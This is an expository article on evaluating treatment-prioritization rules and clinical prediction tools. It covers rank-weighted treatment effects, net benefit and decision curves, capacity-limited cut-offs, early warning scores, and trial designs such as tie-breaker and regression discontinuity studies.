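A hospital that can't observe any one patient's benefit can still check whether the patients at the top of a ranking benefit more as a group. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to do this for any ranking, whether it comes from a risk score, an effect model or a doctor's rule of thumb.

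The method compares the average effect among the top-ranked share of patients, u, with the average effect among everyone:

TOC(u) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | patient is in the top u] − E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Here Y counts good outcomes, so a positive figure means the top-ranked patients gain more than average. Plotting the TOC (targeting operator characteristic) for every value of u gives a curve, which is flat at zero if the ranking is unrelated to benefit.

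Suppose an invented trial of 8,000 patients finds an average absolute risk reduction of 3 points, and two scores rank the same patients differently.

| Share of patients reached | Score A: reduction in the quarter just added | Score A: TOC | Score B: reduction in the quarter just added | Score B: TOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25% | 6 | 3.0 | 2 | −1.0 |
| Top 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Top 75% | 2 | 0.7 | 4 | 0.7 |
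| Everyone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Patients in the top half by score A have an average reduction of 4.5 points, 1.5 above the overall average. If the hospital can reach only a quarter of its patients, choosing them by score A prevents three times as many events as choosing them by score B, which is worse than choosing at random. If it can reach three quarters, the two scores are equally good.

The rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, condenses the curve into one number by taking a weighted average of its height:

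RATE = ∫ α(u) TOC(u) du, for u from 0 to 1

The analyst chooses the weights, α(u). Equal weights give the area under the curve, known as AUTOC. In this rough version with four points, AUTOC is about 1.3 for score A and 0.04 for score B. Weighting each point by u gives the Qini coefficient, which is 0.5 for A and about 0.1 for B. Yadlowsky and colleagues show that AUTOC depends heavily on the first patients in the ranking, so it suits a program with very few places. The Qini coefficient is better at detecting differences when a large share of patients benefit.

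Both need confidence intervals. Suppose the top quarter under score A contains 1,000 treated patients, of whom 100 have the event, and 1,000 untreated patients, of whom 160 do. The 6-point reduction has a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 9 points. Even with 8,000 patients across the four quarters, there are barely enough to show that the top quarter gains more than the average patient. The check must also use different patients from those used to build the score, or it will overstate the score's accuracy. A tougher test is to use the ranking to choose new patients, as in the trial of the Predicted Benefit Intervention score for a care program.

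With enough data, the method can detect small differences. Yadlowsky and colleagues applied it to online advertising, training two models on 320,000 people and testing them on another 320,000. Ranking people by the predicted effect of an advert gave an AUTOC 25% higher than ranking them by their chance of visiting the site anyway. But the advantage disappeared once the adverts reached more than 10% of people, and the rankings showed no clear difference when the outcome was becoming a customer.

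### Who should get intensive blood-pressure treatment?

Doctors already use risk to choose some patients for blood-pressure treatment. American guidelines from 2017 recommend drugs for people with a systolic pressure of 130 to 139 only if their estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 10%. Two large trials, SPRINT and ACCORD-BP, provide data for testing such rules. Both randomly assigned people to a systolic target below 120 or below 140. In SPRINT, which excluded people with diabetes, the lower target reduced cardiovascular events by 25%. In ACCORD-BP, where everyone had type 2 diabetes, the reduction was 12% and could have been due to chance.

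In *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach*, Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) trained a causal forest on 10,672 participants from the two trials, then compared two rules for choosing whom to treat intensively.

| Rule | Estimated reduction in three-year cardiovascular risk among those chosen | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure of 130 or more | 1.65 points | 0.36 to 2.84 |
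| Predicted benefit above zero | 9.36 points | 8.33 to 10.44 |

The second of the two estimates quoted in the previous section is hard to believe. According to the same analysis, 78.9% of the people with a pressure of 130 or more benefited from intensive treatment. If they gained 9.36 points on average, the other 21.1% must have lost about 27 points for the whole group to average 1.65, which would be an astonishingly large harm. The figures could also fit if people with a pressure below 130 gained far more than those above it, but that would be almost as surprising.

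Another reason to doubt the 9.36-point reduction is that it exceeds a typical participant's entire predicted three-year risk. The participants' median predicted risk was about 23% over ten years, or roughly 7% over three.

The comparison has other limits. The analysis included only people who had an event or completed three years of follow-up, which left out roughly a quarter of the participants in the two trials. It counted cardiovascular events but ignored the drugs' side effects. The two rules also select different numbers of people, so the result doesn't show which would do more good with a fixed number of places. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa got similar results when they reweighted the data to resemble 14,575 American adults, but reweighting extends the trial results to a new population without testing them on anyone new. They call for validation in future research.

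Yadlowsky and colleagues had already run a stricter test on the same two trials and found much less. They trained their models on one trial and tested the rankings on the other. They tried a causal forest designed for survival data, a regression-based effect model and three risk scores. None produced an AUTOC that differed significantly from zero in either trial. Two earlier papers had reported that the effect varied between patients in these trials. After corresponding with the researchers, Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that problems in the methods or reporting would tend to invalidate some of those findings.

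The risk scores failed as much as the effect models did. The lower target may help most of these patients about equally, or 14,000 people may be too few to detect the differences. The test was also demanding, since a model trained on people without diabetes had to rank people with it, and vice versa. Still, the result gives a hospital no good reason to replace a risk score with the causal forest, and it doesn't prove that the risk score picks the right patients for intensive treatment.

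### Risk against benefit in five trials

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compared the two kinds of targeting across five randomised trials. The trials tested grants for very poor households in India (796 households in the analysis), job training in the United States (722 people), a licorice gargle for sore throats after surgery (236 patients), acupuncture for chronic headaches (401 patients) and smaller school classes in Tennessee (3,712 children).

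They also asked whether a biased estimate of benefit is better than none. To imitate the confounding in routine records, they deleted up to 40% of the trial data, selecting records by how well people seemed to have responded. In the abstract of the first version, from November 2024, they conclude that choosing people by risk is "almost always inferior" to choosing them by predicted benefit, even when the predictions are biased.

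Sharma and Wilder (2025) make a much weaker claim in the version published at a machine-learning conference. They report that benefit-based targeting wins by a wide margin when the effects can be estimated very accurately, even if the estimates are biased. To simulate that accuracy, they let the ranking use information about people's actual outcomes. They add that most of the trials did not contain enough data to estimate individual effects accurately.

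The ranking in that simulation used the corrected figures described above, in which a treated patient counts as 21 points or −179, depending on whether he has a clot. No hospital could use such a ranking, because it depends on events that have not happened yet. The first version seems to rest on the same kind of ranking, because three of the five rows in its results table reappear unchanged in the later version, where they are labelled as using observed outcomes.

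When the rankings used only information available in advance, benefit-based targeting clearly beat risk-based targeting only in the trial on class sizes. It also tended to do better in the job training trial, but the difference was uncertain. In the two medical trials and the one on grants, the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Risk-based targeting tended to do better than choosing people at random, but that difference was uncertain in all five trials.

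So the first version supports a claim about what would happen if somebody could predict benefit very well. The later version also supports that claim, and shows that ordinary trial data rarely allow such accurate prediction. The only clear success came in by far the largest trial, which fits the simulation by Philipona and colleagues. Both medical trials had fewer participants than the smallest trials in that simulation.

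Some people would put the worst-off first even if others would gain more. Sharma and Wilder tested how strong that preference would have to be for risk-based targeting to do as well as benefit-based targeting. In the cases where benefit-based targeting did better, a gain for someone at the 75th percentile of risk usually had to count at least four and a half times as much as the same gain for someone at the 25th.

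Sharma and Wilder also suggest that large administrative datasets may be more useful for targeting than people have assumed, because a shortage of data seemed to do more damage than bias. That would be useful to hospitals, which have plenty of records and few trials. But the evidence that benefit-based targeting can withstand bias comes mostly from the rankings that used people's actual outcomes. They also created the bias by deleting data, and doctors' choices may distort real records in other ways.

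## Where should the cut-off be set?

A hospital that ranks its patients by risk or by predicted benefit has to decide how far down the list to go. If it has enough staff for everyone who would gain, it should act whenever a patient's expected benefit outweighs the harm and expense of acting. If it doesn't, it should start with the patients who would gain most and stop when its staff can take on no more.

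### When there is enough capacity

Let r be a patient's baseline risk and R the relative risk reduction, so that acting prevents r × R events on average. Let c be the cost of acting on one patient, measured in prevented events. It includes side effects, staff time and the attention that one alert takes away from others. The hospital should act when

r × R > c

or, put another way, when r is greater than c ÷ R. This cut-off, p, is the risk at which acting and not acting are equally good.

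In the blood-thinner example, the injection removes 40% of the risk of a clot and causes a serious bleed in one patient in a hundred. If a bleed is as bad as a clot and nothing else matters, c is 0.01 and the cut-off is 0.01 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5%. The invented hospital's 5% cut-off makes sense if a bleed is twice as bad as a clot.

The cut-off should be lower when the treatment is more effective. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug removes 10% of the risk of a heart attack, the cut-off is 10%, and if it removes 20%, the cut-off is 5%.

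The cut-off for an alert also depends on how often doctors accept it. Suppose that reading an alert is a thousandth as bad as having a clot. If doctors accept every alert recommending the injection, the cut-off is 2.75%. If they accept one in ten, whatever the patient's risk, they read ten alerts for each injection given, and the cut-off rises to 5%. An alert that doctors usually dismiss should therefore fire for fewer patients.

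Sometimes no cut-off on the risk score works. In the earlier example where the middle stratum gained most, the absolute risk reductions were 1 percentage point in the top stratum, 2.4 in the middle and 0.5 in the bottom. If acting is worthwhile only when it reduces absolute risk by more than 1.25 points, the hospital should treat only the middle stratum, but any cut-off that includes the middle stratum also includes the top one. The hospital would need to predict each patient's absolute risk reduction and act when it exceeds that threshold.

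### Net benefit

Net benefit is a way to compare cut-offs by counting the patients whom a tool correctly and incorrectly selects. A true positive is a patient selected by the tool who would have the event without the intervention, and a false positive is one who would not. Suppose that acting on a true positive does an amount of good B, and acting on a false positive does an amount of harm H. At a risk of p, the expected good and harm are equal by definition:

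p × B = (1 − p) × H, so H ÷ B = p ÷ (1 − p)

One false positive therefore cancels out p ÷ (1 − p) true positives. At p = 10%, that is one ninth. Subtracting the false positives at this rate, and dividing by the number of patients, n, gives

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. As Vickers and colleagues explain, a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 true positives in every 100 patients with no false positives at all.

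The next table applies the formula to the earlier population of 10,000, with 1,000 patients at 20% risk, 3,000 at 8% and 6,000 at 2%.

| Patients selected | Net benefit at p = 1% | Net benefit at p = 5% | Net benefit at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top stratum | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Top and middle strata | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Everyone | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.049 |

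The top stratum contains 200 true positives and 800 false positives, so at p = 10% its net benefit is (200 − 800 ÷ 9) ÷ 10,000, or about 0.011. At the same p, acting on everyone would do more harm than good. At p = 5%, adding the middle stratum raises net benefit from 0.016 to 0.025. In every column, selecting exactly the strata whose risk is above p gives the highest net benefit.

These figures can be converted back into events. If the intervention removes 25% of everybody's risk, p = 10% means that the burden of acting on one patient is equivalent to 0.025 events. Treating the top stratum prevents 50 events and imposes a burden equivalent to 25, for a net gain of 25. The formula gives the same answer, because a net benefit of 0.011 is 111 true positives per 10,000 patients, and each is worth 0.25 − 0.025 = 0.225 events.

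People can reasonably disagree about p, so analysts usually plot net benefit for a range of values. The graph, called a decision curve, includes lines for acting on everyone and on no one. Vickers and colleagues illustrate it with an invented study of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer, 10% of whom have an aggressive form. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has a p of 10%. At that value, using their example model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing an aggressive cancer. If p is below 2% or 3%, it is better to biopsy everyone. Vickers and colleagues stop the curve at 20% because they think it would be unreasonable to demand a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy.

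### When places run out

Suppose that p is 5% but staff have time for only 1,000 of the 10,000 patients. The hospital would like to treat the top two strata but can treat only the top one, so net benefit falls from 0.025 to 0.016. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) calls the lower figure the realized net benefit and provides formulas for calculating it before a hospital starts using a model.

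They distinguish an absolute limit, such as having only three intensive-care beds, from a relative one that the hospital can exceed at extra cost, for example by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Converting beds recovers some of the lost net benefit, but a false positive costs more in a converted bed, so the risk cut-off for using one should be higher.

Overtime raises the cut-off for the extra places it provides. With a 25% relative reduction and a normal cost of 0.0125 events per patient, treating the top stratum gives a gain of 37.5 events after costs. Treating the middle stratum too, at the same cost per patient, would raise the total gain to 60. If the 3,000 extra places require overtime that raises their cost by 40%, the cut-off for those places is 7%. The middle stratum, at 8% risk, still qualifies, and the total gain is 45 events. If overtime doubles the cost,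 the cut-off is 10% and the hospital should leave the middle stratum untreated.

Capacity also affects how well calibrated a score needs to be. If the hospital is filling 1,000 places from the top of a list, the score only has to rank patients correctly, so poor calibration may not matter. With ample capacity and a p of 10%, a model that estimates everyone's risk at twice its true value gives patients in the middle stratum a score of 16% instead of 8%. The tool then selects them too, and net benefit falls from 0.011 to 0.004.

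The number of high-risk patients also varies from day to day. A team with ten places could take the ten patients with the highest scores each morning, which keeps its workload steady, but on a quiet day the tenth patient may have little to gain. A fixed cut-off avoids that problem but might select 25 patients on a busy Monday. The team can combine the two by filling its places in order of score and leaving the rest empty once scores fall below p. Intensive-care beds are harder to manage because a patient may occupy one for days. Giving the last bed to someone just above p could mean turning away a much sicker patient the next day, so the cut-off should rise as the beds fill.

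Some programs instead select a fixed share of patients. For example, a trial among American veterans prescribed opioids used the top 1% and top 5% of risk. *Using workload capacity indicators to evaluate rule-based early warning tools* (2026) recommends considering clinicians' workload alongside a tool's accuracy when setting a cut-off, and presents a graph that shows both.

### When groups benefit by different amounts

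Net benefit treats every true positive as equally valuable, but an intervention may help some groups more than others. When it does, a single decision curve for the whole population can favour the wrong choice, as *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* shows (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

One example has two groups of 100,000 people, half of whom are ill. Treating an ill person adds 60 points of quality of life in group 1 and 45 in group 2. Treating a healthy person takes away 4 points in group 1 and 3 in group 2. The ratio of benefit to harm is 15 to 1 in both groups, so the cut-off probability, p, is 6.25% for both. A model misses 10% of the ill people in group 1 but only 2% of those in group 2.

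Compared with treating everyone, using the model lowers net benefit by about 0.017 in group 1 and raises it by about 0.023 in group 2. Average net benefit rises, so the model looks better on the population-wide curve. But a unit of net benefit is worth 60 quality-of-life points in group 1 and only 45 in group 2. With the model, group 1 loses 1.04 points per person and group 2 gains 1.02, so treating everyone is slightly better overall. Treating everyone in group 1 and using the model only in group 2 would be better still.

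This conflict can't happen if the model does better than the alternative in every group. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend calculating net benefit separately for important groups, and checking further only if the model does better than the alternative in some groups and worse in others.

SCORE2 is a European model that predicts the ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or similar event. In one analysis, using it to start cholesterol-lowering treatment at a risk of 3%, rather than treating everyone, lowered net benefit by 0.0016 among men and raised it by 0.0035 among women. With equal numbers of men and women, using the score is better overall unless a true positive is worth more than about 2.16 times as much among men as among women. A meta-analysis put the relative risk reduction at 28% for men and 15% for women, a ratio of 1.87, so using the score is still better. If the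 reduction for women were 12%, the ratio would exceed 2.16 and treating everyone would be better.

But 3% would probably not be the right cut-off for both sexes if the relative reductions really differed that much. If the side effects and inconvenience of treatment are equally bad for men and women, and 3% is right for men, the rule c ÷ R gives 5.6% for women. Using different cut-offs for different demographic groups also raises questions of fairness.

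The poor result among men may simply mean that SCORE2 was badly calibrated for them. Wang and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated model should not do worse than treating everyone, so a hospital with enough data could correct the scores. Another difficulty is that subgroups often contain too little data, which is why Vickers and colleagues advised analysts in 2017 to look at the whole population first. Wang and colleagues accept this as a reasonable starting point when subgroup estimates are imprecise.

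### Cut-offs for early warning scores

Many hospitals use an early warning score to find patients who are getting worse. The National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, gives points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. Staff can calculate the score at the bedside without a computer. In England, where hospitals use an updated version, the threshold for urgent review is a score of 5.

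In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six scores using records of 362,926 hospital stays at seven American hospitals. They looked for patients who died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours. To make the comparison fair, they matched the other scores' cut-offs to a NEWS of 5 for moderate risk and 7 for high risk.

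At the moderate-risk cut-off, a machine-learning score called eCART would have found 66 fewer deteriorating patients than NEWS but alerted staff to 41,540 fewer patients. NEWS would be the better choice only for a hospital willing to respond to about 630 extra patients to find one more who deteriorates, which means a p below 0.2%.

A score that triggers more alerts can be better if it also finds more of the patients who deteriorate. At the high-risk cut-off, eCART would have alerted staff to 8,686 more patients than the Epic Deterioration Index, a widely available commercial score, but it would also have found 3,744 more deteriorating patients. Few hospitals would reject that trade-off, which amounts to about one more deteriorating patient found for every two or three extra alerts.

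A higher cut-off also leaves less time to act. The median warning time for NEWS was 31 hours at a score of 5 and 8 hours at a score of 7. Part of the drop occurs because Edelson and colleagues counted the warning time as zero for patients who never reached 7. Net benefit doesn't account for timing, so a warning one hour before a patient collapses counts the same as one the day before.

### The Danish study

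*Complex models, marginal benefits*, a Danish study released as a preprint in 2025, compared how well different scores predicted death within 24 hours in 2.16 million admissions to 15 hospitals between 2018 and 2023. A machine-learning model that used vital signs, age, sex, laboratory results and medical history had an AUC of 0.932, compared with 0.902 for NEWS. NEWS-Light, a version of NEWS without blood pressure and temperature, had an AUC of 0.879.

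Even at the cut-off with the largest difference, the machine-learning model's net benefit exceeded that of NEWS by the equivalent of only 1.8 more correct identifications per 10,000 patients. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the later version in *The Lancet Digital Health* puts the gain at 1.9 and breaks it down by risk.

| Patients | Gain from machine learning over NEWS, per 10,000 patients | Loss from using NEWS-Light instead of NEWS, per 10,000 patients |
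|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9 | 1.7 (preprint) |
| NEWS of 0 to 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| NEWS of 7 or more | 78.1 | 60.2 |

The high-risk group's gain is large but applies to few patients. Yesil does not give the size of each group, but the reported gains imply a rough upper limit for this one. If they are consistent with the overall figure, and patients with a NEWS of 5 or 6 gain at least as much as patients with lower scores, the high-risk group can be no more than about 1.3% of all patients. At that size, it would account for about 1.0 of the 1.9 extra identifications, with the other 0.9 coming from everyone else.

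Suppose that of 10,000 patients, 9,000 are at low risk, 900 at middle risk and 100 at high risk. The low-risk and high-risk groups then supply about 0.8 identifications each, leaving 0.3 for the middle group. The gains may not add up exactly, because different groups can show their largest difference at different cut-offs. If they don't, the high-risk group could be larger than 1.3% and supply more than half of the total.

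The gain per patient is about 87 times as large in the high-risk group as in the low-risk group, and much of this difference probably comes from the high-risk group's higher death rate. If deaths within 24 hours are also 87 times as common in that group, the model finds the same extra share of deaths in both groups. For example, if 5% of high-risk patients and 0.06% of low-risk patients die within a day, the gain is about 15% of the deaths in each group. If deaths are only 40 times as common among high-risk patients, the extra share is about twice as large for them.

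Comparisons between studies have the same problem. *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score* describes a version of NEWS for emergency departments that takes account of age and sex. At a 5% cut-off, in a population with 24 deaths per 1,000 patients, this version would identify an additional 15% of deaths, or 36 per 10,000 patients, with no more false positives than NEWS. The figure in the Danish study was 1.9 per 10,000, but the Danish researchers counted only deaths within 24 hours, which are much rarer than the deaths at any point in hospital counted here.

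Yesil recommends reserving the complex model for high-risk patients. The net benefit figures alone don't justify this, because they already include a deduction for false alarms, so even the gain of 0.9 among low-risk patients is an improvement. A hospital would need some other reason to exclude low-risk patients, such as the cost of running the software.

The case for using NEWS-Light on low-risk patients is stronger, because it saves nurses' time. The researchers estimate that the simpler score could free the equivalent of 98 full-time staff a year. If that estimate covers the same 15 hospitals, which had about 430,000 admissions a year, each additional correct identification with the full NEWS takes more than one extra full-time post. But staff need the full NEWS to know who is at low risk. If nurses stop measuring blood pressure in patients who seem stable, they may miss a fall that would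 have moved someone into the high-risk group.

The researchers also had to account for the effects of treatment. If staff respond to a high score and save the patient, the score looks like a false alarm in the record. A hospital deciding whom to treat needs to know the risk without treatment, so the researchers used propensity score weighting to correct for treatment given after the score. In the usual form of this method, analysts estimate each patient's chance of being treated, then give more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones.

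Suppose that 100 patients have the same high score. Doctors treat 80 of them, of whom 4 die, and leave 20 untreated, of whom 4 also die. In total, 8 of the 100 die, so a predicted risk of 20% looks much too high. But each untreated patient had a one in five chance of going untreated, so the analyst counts each of them five times. The weighted group has 100 patients and 20 deaths, which matches the prediction.

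Confounding can still distort the result. If some untreated patients were already dying and had chosen comfort care, and the records don't show this, the weighting also counts each of their deaths five times, which exaggerates the risk for everyone else. Weighting also becomes unreliable when doctors treat almost everyone. If they had treated 98 of the 100 patients, each of the other two would count as 50. Both problems are likely to be worst among high-risk patients, for whom the reported gain is largest.

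Even correctly identifying a patient as high-risk may not help that patient. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* reports that neither systematic reviews nor randomised trials have found a clear clinical benefit from NEWS or other early warning scores. Staff may already know that a patient with a NEWS of 7 is very ill. The Danish researchers recommend trials that randomly assign groups of patients to NEWS or NEWS-Light, which would show whether the measurements missing from NEWS-Light affect care.

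## How can a restricted deployment be tested?

Suppose a hospital has switched on an alert for patients whose predicted risk is 10% or more. Its managers would need a separate comparison to find out each of three things: whether the alert helps those patients, whether it helps them more than it would help everyone else, and whether another way of choosing patients would do better.

| Question | Comparison |
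|---|---|
| Does the alert help the selected patients? | Patients above the cut-off with the alert and patients above the cut-off without it |
| Does it help them more than it would help the rest? | The alert's effect above the cut-off and its effect below the cut-off |
| Is this selection rule better than another? | All patients under one rule and all patients under the other |

To find out whether the selected patients benefit more than others, the hospital has to use the alert for some low-risk patients too, even if it never plans to do so routinely. To compare two selection rules, it needs to study the patients selected by only one of them. If a risk score and a benefit score each select 1,000 patients and 700 are on both lists, the choice of rule affects only the 600 patients who are on one list, 300 from each.

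A trial that gives the alert to a random half of all patients can help answer all three questions, because analysts can apply any rule to its data afterwards, as in the ranking checks described earlier. Comparing selected patients before and after they get the alert cannot answer any of them, because people chosen when they are at their worst tend to improve anyway.

### Silent running

Most hospitals can start with silent running, in which the software scores real patients but hides the scores from clinicians. Analysts then compare the scores with what happens to the patients.

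Running a model silently can expose serious faults. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, in silent running. The new infants differed from the earlier ones in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the image format had changed. After the developers dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of patients.

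The hospital can also count how many alerts the tool would produce and how often data are missing or arrive too late. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends locking the model before this phase, checking its calibration in subgroups, and recording how often it runs on patients it was not built for. Practice varies widely, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that there is no formal guidance on silent evaluation, so two hospitals that report a silent trial may have checked different things.

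Silent running relies on clinicians not seeing the scores and on later patients resembling the ones scored. It cannot show whether the alert helps anyone, because nobody acts on it. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) makes the same point about past records, but adds that those records can set an upper limit on the benefit if each patient gets at most one alert. If 200 patients have an event after the point when the alert would have fired, the alert cannot prevent more than 200 events.

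### Randomising patients or clinics

The most direct way to measure an alert's effect in each risk stratum is to switch it on for a random half of the patients in that stratum and compare event rates between the two halves. This works if patients without the alert get the care they would have had if the tool didn't exist, but doctors who treat both groups may learn from the alerts and treat patients without them differently. Suppose an alert raises the share of patients who get an injection from 40% to 70%, and the same doctors start giving it to 50% of the patients without an alert. The measured difference will be 20 percentage points, although the tool's real effect is 30. The trial also can't show what happens when alerts fire for every eligible patient, because each doctor sees only half of those alerts.

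Randomising whole clinics avoids both problems, but patients at the same clinic share doctors and habits, so each one adds less information. The number of patients needed is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinics. With 100 patients per clinic and a ρ of 0.02, the trial needs about three times as many patients. It also needs enough clinics for chance to balance them, since one unusually good clinic out of six could decide the result. If some clinics use one selection rule and others use another, the trial tests the rules directly, including their effect on workload. It can't easily separate the effect of the rule from that of any training or extra staff that came with it.

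In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic eventually gets the tool, but at a randomly assigned time. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) mentions one in Wales that tested a score for predicting emergency admissions. Analysts compare clinics that have the tool with clinics still waiting for it, and each clinic with its own past. They need the waiting clinics because outcomes change over time. If events fell from 20% to 18% over a year for unrelated reasons, analysts who compared only before and after would wrongly attribute the drop to the tool.

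The design assumes that such trends are similar across clinics. The usual analysis also assumes that the effect stays the same however long a clinic has had the tool, which is wrong if staff begin ignoring the alerts after six months. Long-term effects are hard to measure because every clinic has the tool by the end, leaving none for comparison.

### Randomising around the cut-off

A hospital that is unwilling to withhold an alert from its sickest patients, or to spend staff time on its healthiest, can still randomise those in between. For example, everyone with a predicted risk above 15% gets the alert, nobody below 5% does, and a computer assigns the rest at random. This is called a tie-breaker design. In its simplest form, it replaces one cut-off with two (*Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs*, 2021).

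Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, calculated how much this helps. Let Δ be the share of patients randomised, centred on the middle of the ranking. Compared with a single sharp cut-off, the number of patients needed for the same precision falls by a factor of

1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

Randomising the middle half of patients by score makes the study about 2.3 times as efficient as using a sharp cut-off, and randomising everyone makes it 4 times as efficient. If the scores follow a bell curve rather than an even spread, the maximum gain is 2.75 times. These figures assume that half of the patients get the intervention and that outcomes change linearly with the score. Most risk tools select far fewer than half, but randomising only the second-highest tenth still cut the variance of the most important estimate to about 60% of its value under a comparable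 sharp cut-off.

The comparison is as trustworthy as an ordinary trial for patients within the randomised band, but it doesn't directly show the effect on patients outside it, including those at highest risk.

Owen and Varian recall a milk experiment in Lanarkshire, described in 1931, in which some schools gave the milk to the children who seemed to need it most. That may have been good for the children, but it made the milk's effect very hard to measure. They suggest a tie-breaker might have been a good compromise.

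A hospital group can also randomise the cut-off, with some clinics using 5% and others 10%. The two sets of clinics then differ only in how they treat patients who score between 5% and 10%, so the trial shows whether including those patients is worthwhile. This holds only if the extra alerts don't change how staff respond to the other alerts. The trial can't show whether the alert helps patients who score above 10%, because they get it at every clinic.

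### Comparing patients on either side of a cut-off

A hospital can test the alert without randomisation by comparing patients just above the cut-off with patients just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. If the cut-off is 10%, a patient who scores 10.1% differs little from one who scores 9.9%, but only the first gets the alert. Analysts fit a line to the outcomes on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off.

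Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, distinguish sharp designs, in which everyone gets what the rule dictates, from fuzzy ones, in which some people don't. In a fuzzy design, analysts divide the effect on the outcome of crossing the cut-off by the effect on the chance of getting the intervention. If crossing the cut-off lowers the event rate by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of getting the intervention by 40 percentage points, the intervention lowers the event rate by 5 percentage points among patients whose care the cut-off changed.

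In one example, researchers wanted to know whether the contrast dye used in some scans harmed the kidneys. They studied 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for a suspected clot in the lung. Doctors were much more likely to order a scan with contrast dye when the test result was above a cut-off. Patients above the cut-off were about 60 years old on average and those below it about 50, but the gap was much smaller near the cut-off. Having a result just above the cut-off rather than just below it changed a standard measure of kidney function by −0.1 units (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.1). The estimated effect of the scan was −0.4 units (−4.9 to 4.0). The ratio of the two estimates implies that crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a scan by only about 25 percentage points, which is why the second interval is much wider.

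The comparison assumes that patients just above and just below the cut-off are alike. It can mislead if a doctor repeats a blood-pressure reading until the score crosses the cut-off, or if another part of care changes at the same score. Analysts check whether age or other characteristics jump at the cut-off and whether scores bunch on one side, but passing these checks doesn't prove that the comparison is fair. Even a good study measures the alert's effect only near the cut-off. It could help a hospital decide whether to move the cut-off from 10% to 9%, but it can't show whether the alert helps patients whose risk is 40%.

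Scores that change during a hospital stay cause another problem. Analysts may use each patient's highest score, which correctly shows who ever got an alert. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, shows how this can make comparisons misleading. Suppose the cut-off is 5, and a woman scores 5 in the morning. Without treatment she would have reached 8 by evening, but the alert leads to treatment and her score falls to 4. Her highest score is 5, so analysts compare her with patients who never scored above 4, even though she was deteriorating and they may not have been.

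In one of Hait's examples, an alert that lowers risk by 4 percentage points appears to raise it by 1. That alert lowers some later scores and raises others, so the check for bunching detects no problem. Using the first score instead avoids the bias if early and late treatment work equally well.

### When the model changes during the study

Ordinary regression discontinuity also assumes that the model and cut-off stay the same. If a hospital updates the model during use, a score of 12% in January may not mean the same as 12% in June, and June's model may depend on what happened to January's patients. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the method for tools that are updated in this way.

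When the model or cut-off is updated during a deployment, evaluators can calculate the score each patient would have had under each version, then compare patients who got the intervention with those who had similar sets of scores but didn't. Updates can even help this comparison, because a patient who scores 12% gets the intervention while the cut-off is 10% but not after it rises to 15%, so similar patients end up in both groups.

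The method assumes that expected outcomes change smoothly with all these scores, and that researchers can reconstruct the scores patients would have had at other points in the sequence. In a simulated referral program, the cut-off started at 10%, later changed every 100 patients to keep referrals at 30%, and settled at about 18%. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points; the true figure was 24.7. In an example run where the model itself was changing, the estimate was 13.2 points (confidence interval 3.9 to 22.5), and the true effect was 9.0.

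Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues tested the method only on simulated outcomes. They recommend waiting before the first model update and limiting how often updates occur, because a model that changes too quickly may follow random noise. The method measures the effect of referring patients, whether or not they attend. Like other regression discontinuity designs, it usually needs more patients than a randomised trial.

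### How many patients does a trial need?

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) at the usual 5% two-sided significance level. A trial that randomises individual patients needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each arm, where p₁ is the event rate without the tool and p₂ is the rate with it. The next table applies this to the three strata from the earlier example, with a relative risk reduction of 25% in each.

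| Risk without the tool | Risk with the tool | Patients per arm | Expected events in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | about 900 | about 315 |
| 8% | 6% | about 2,550 | about 360 |
| 2% | 1.5% | about 10,800 | about 380 |

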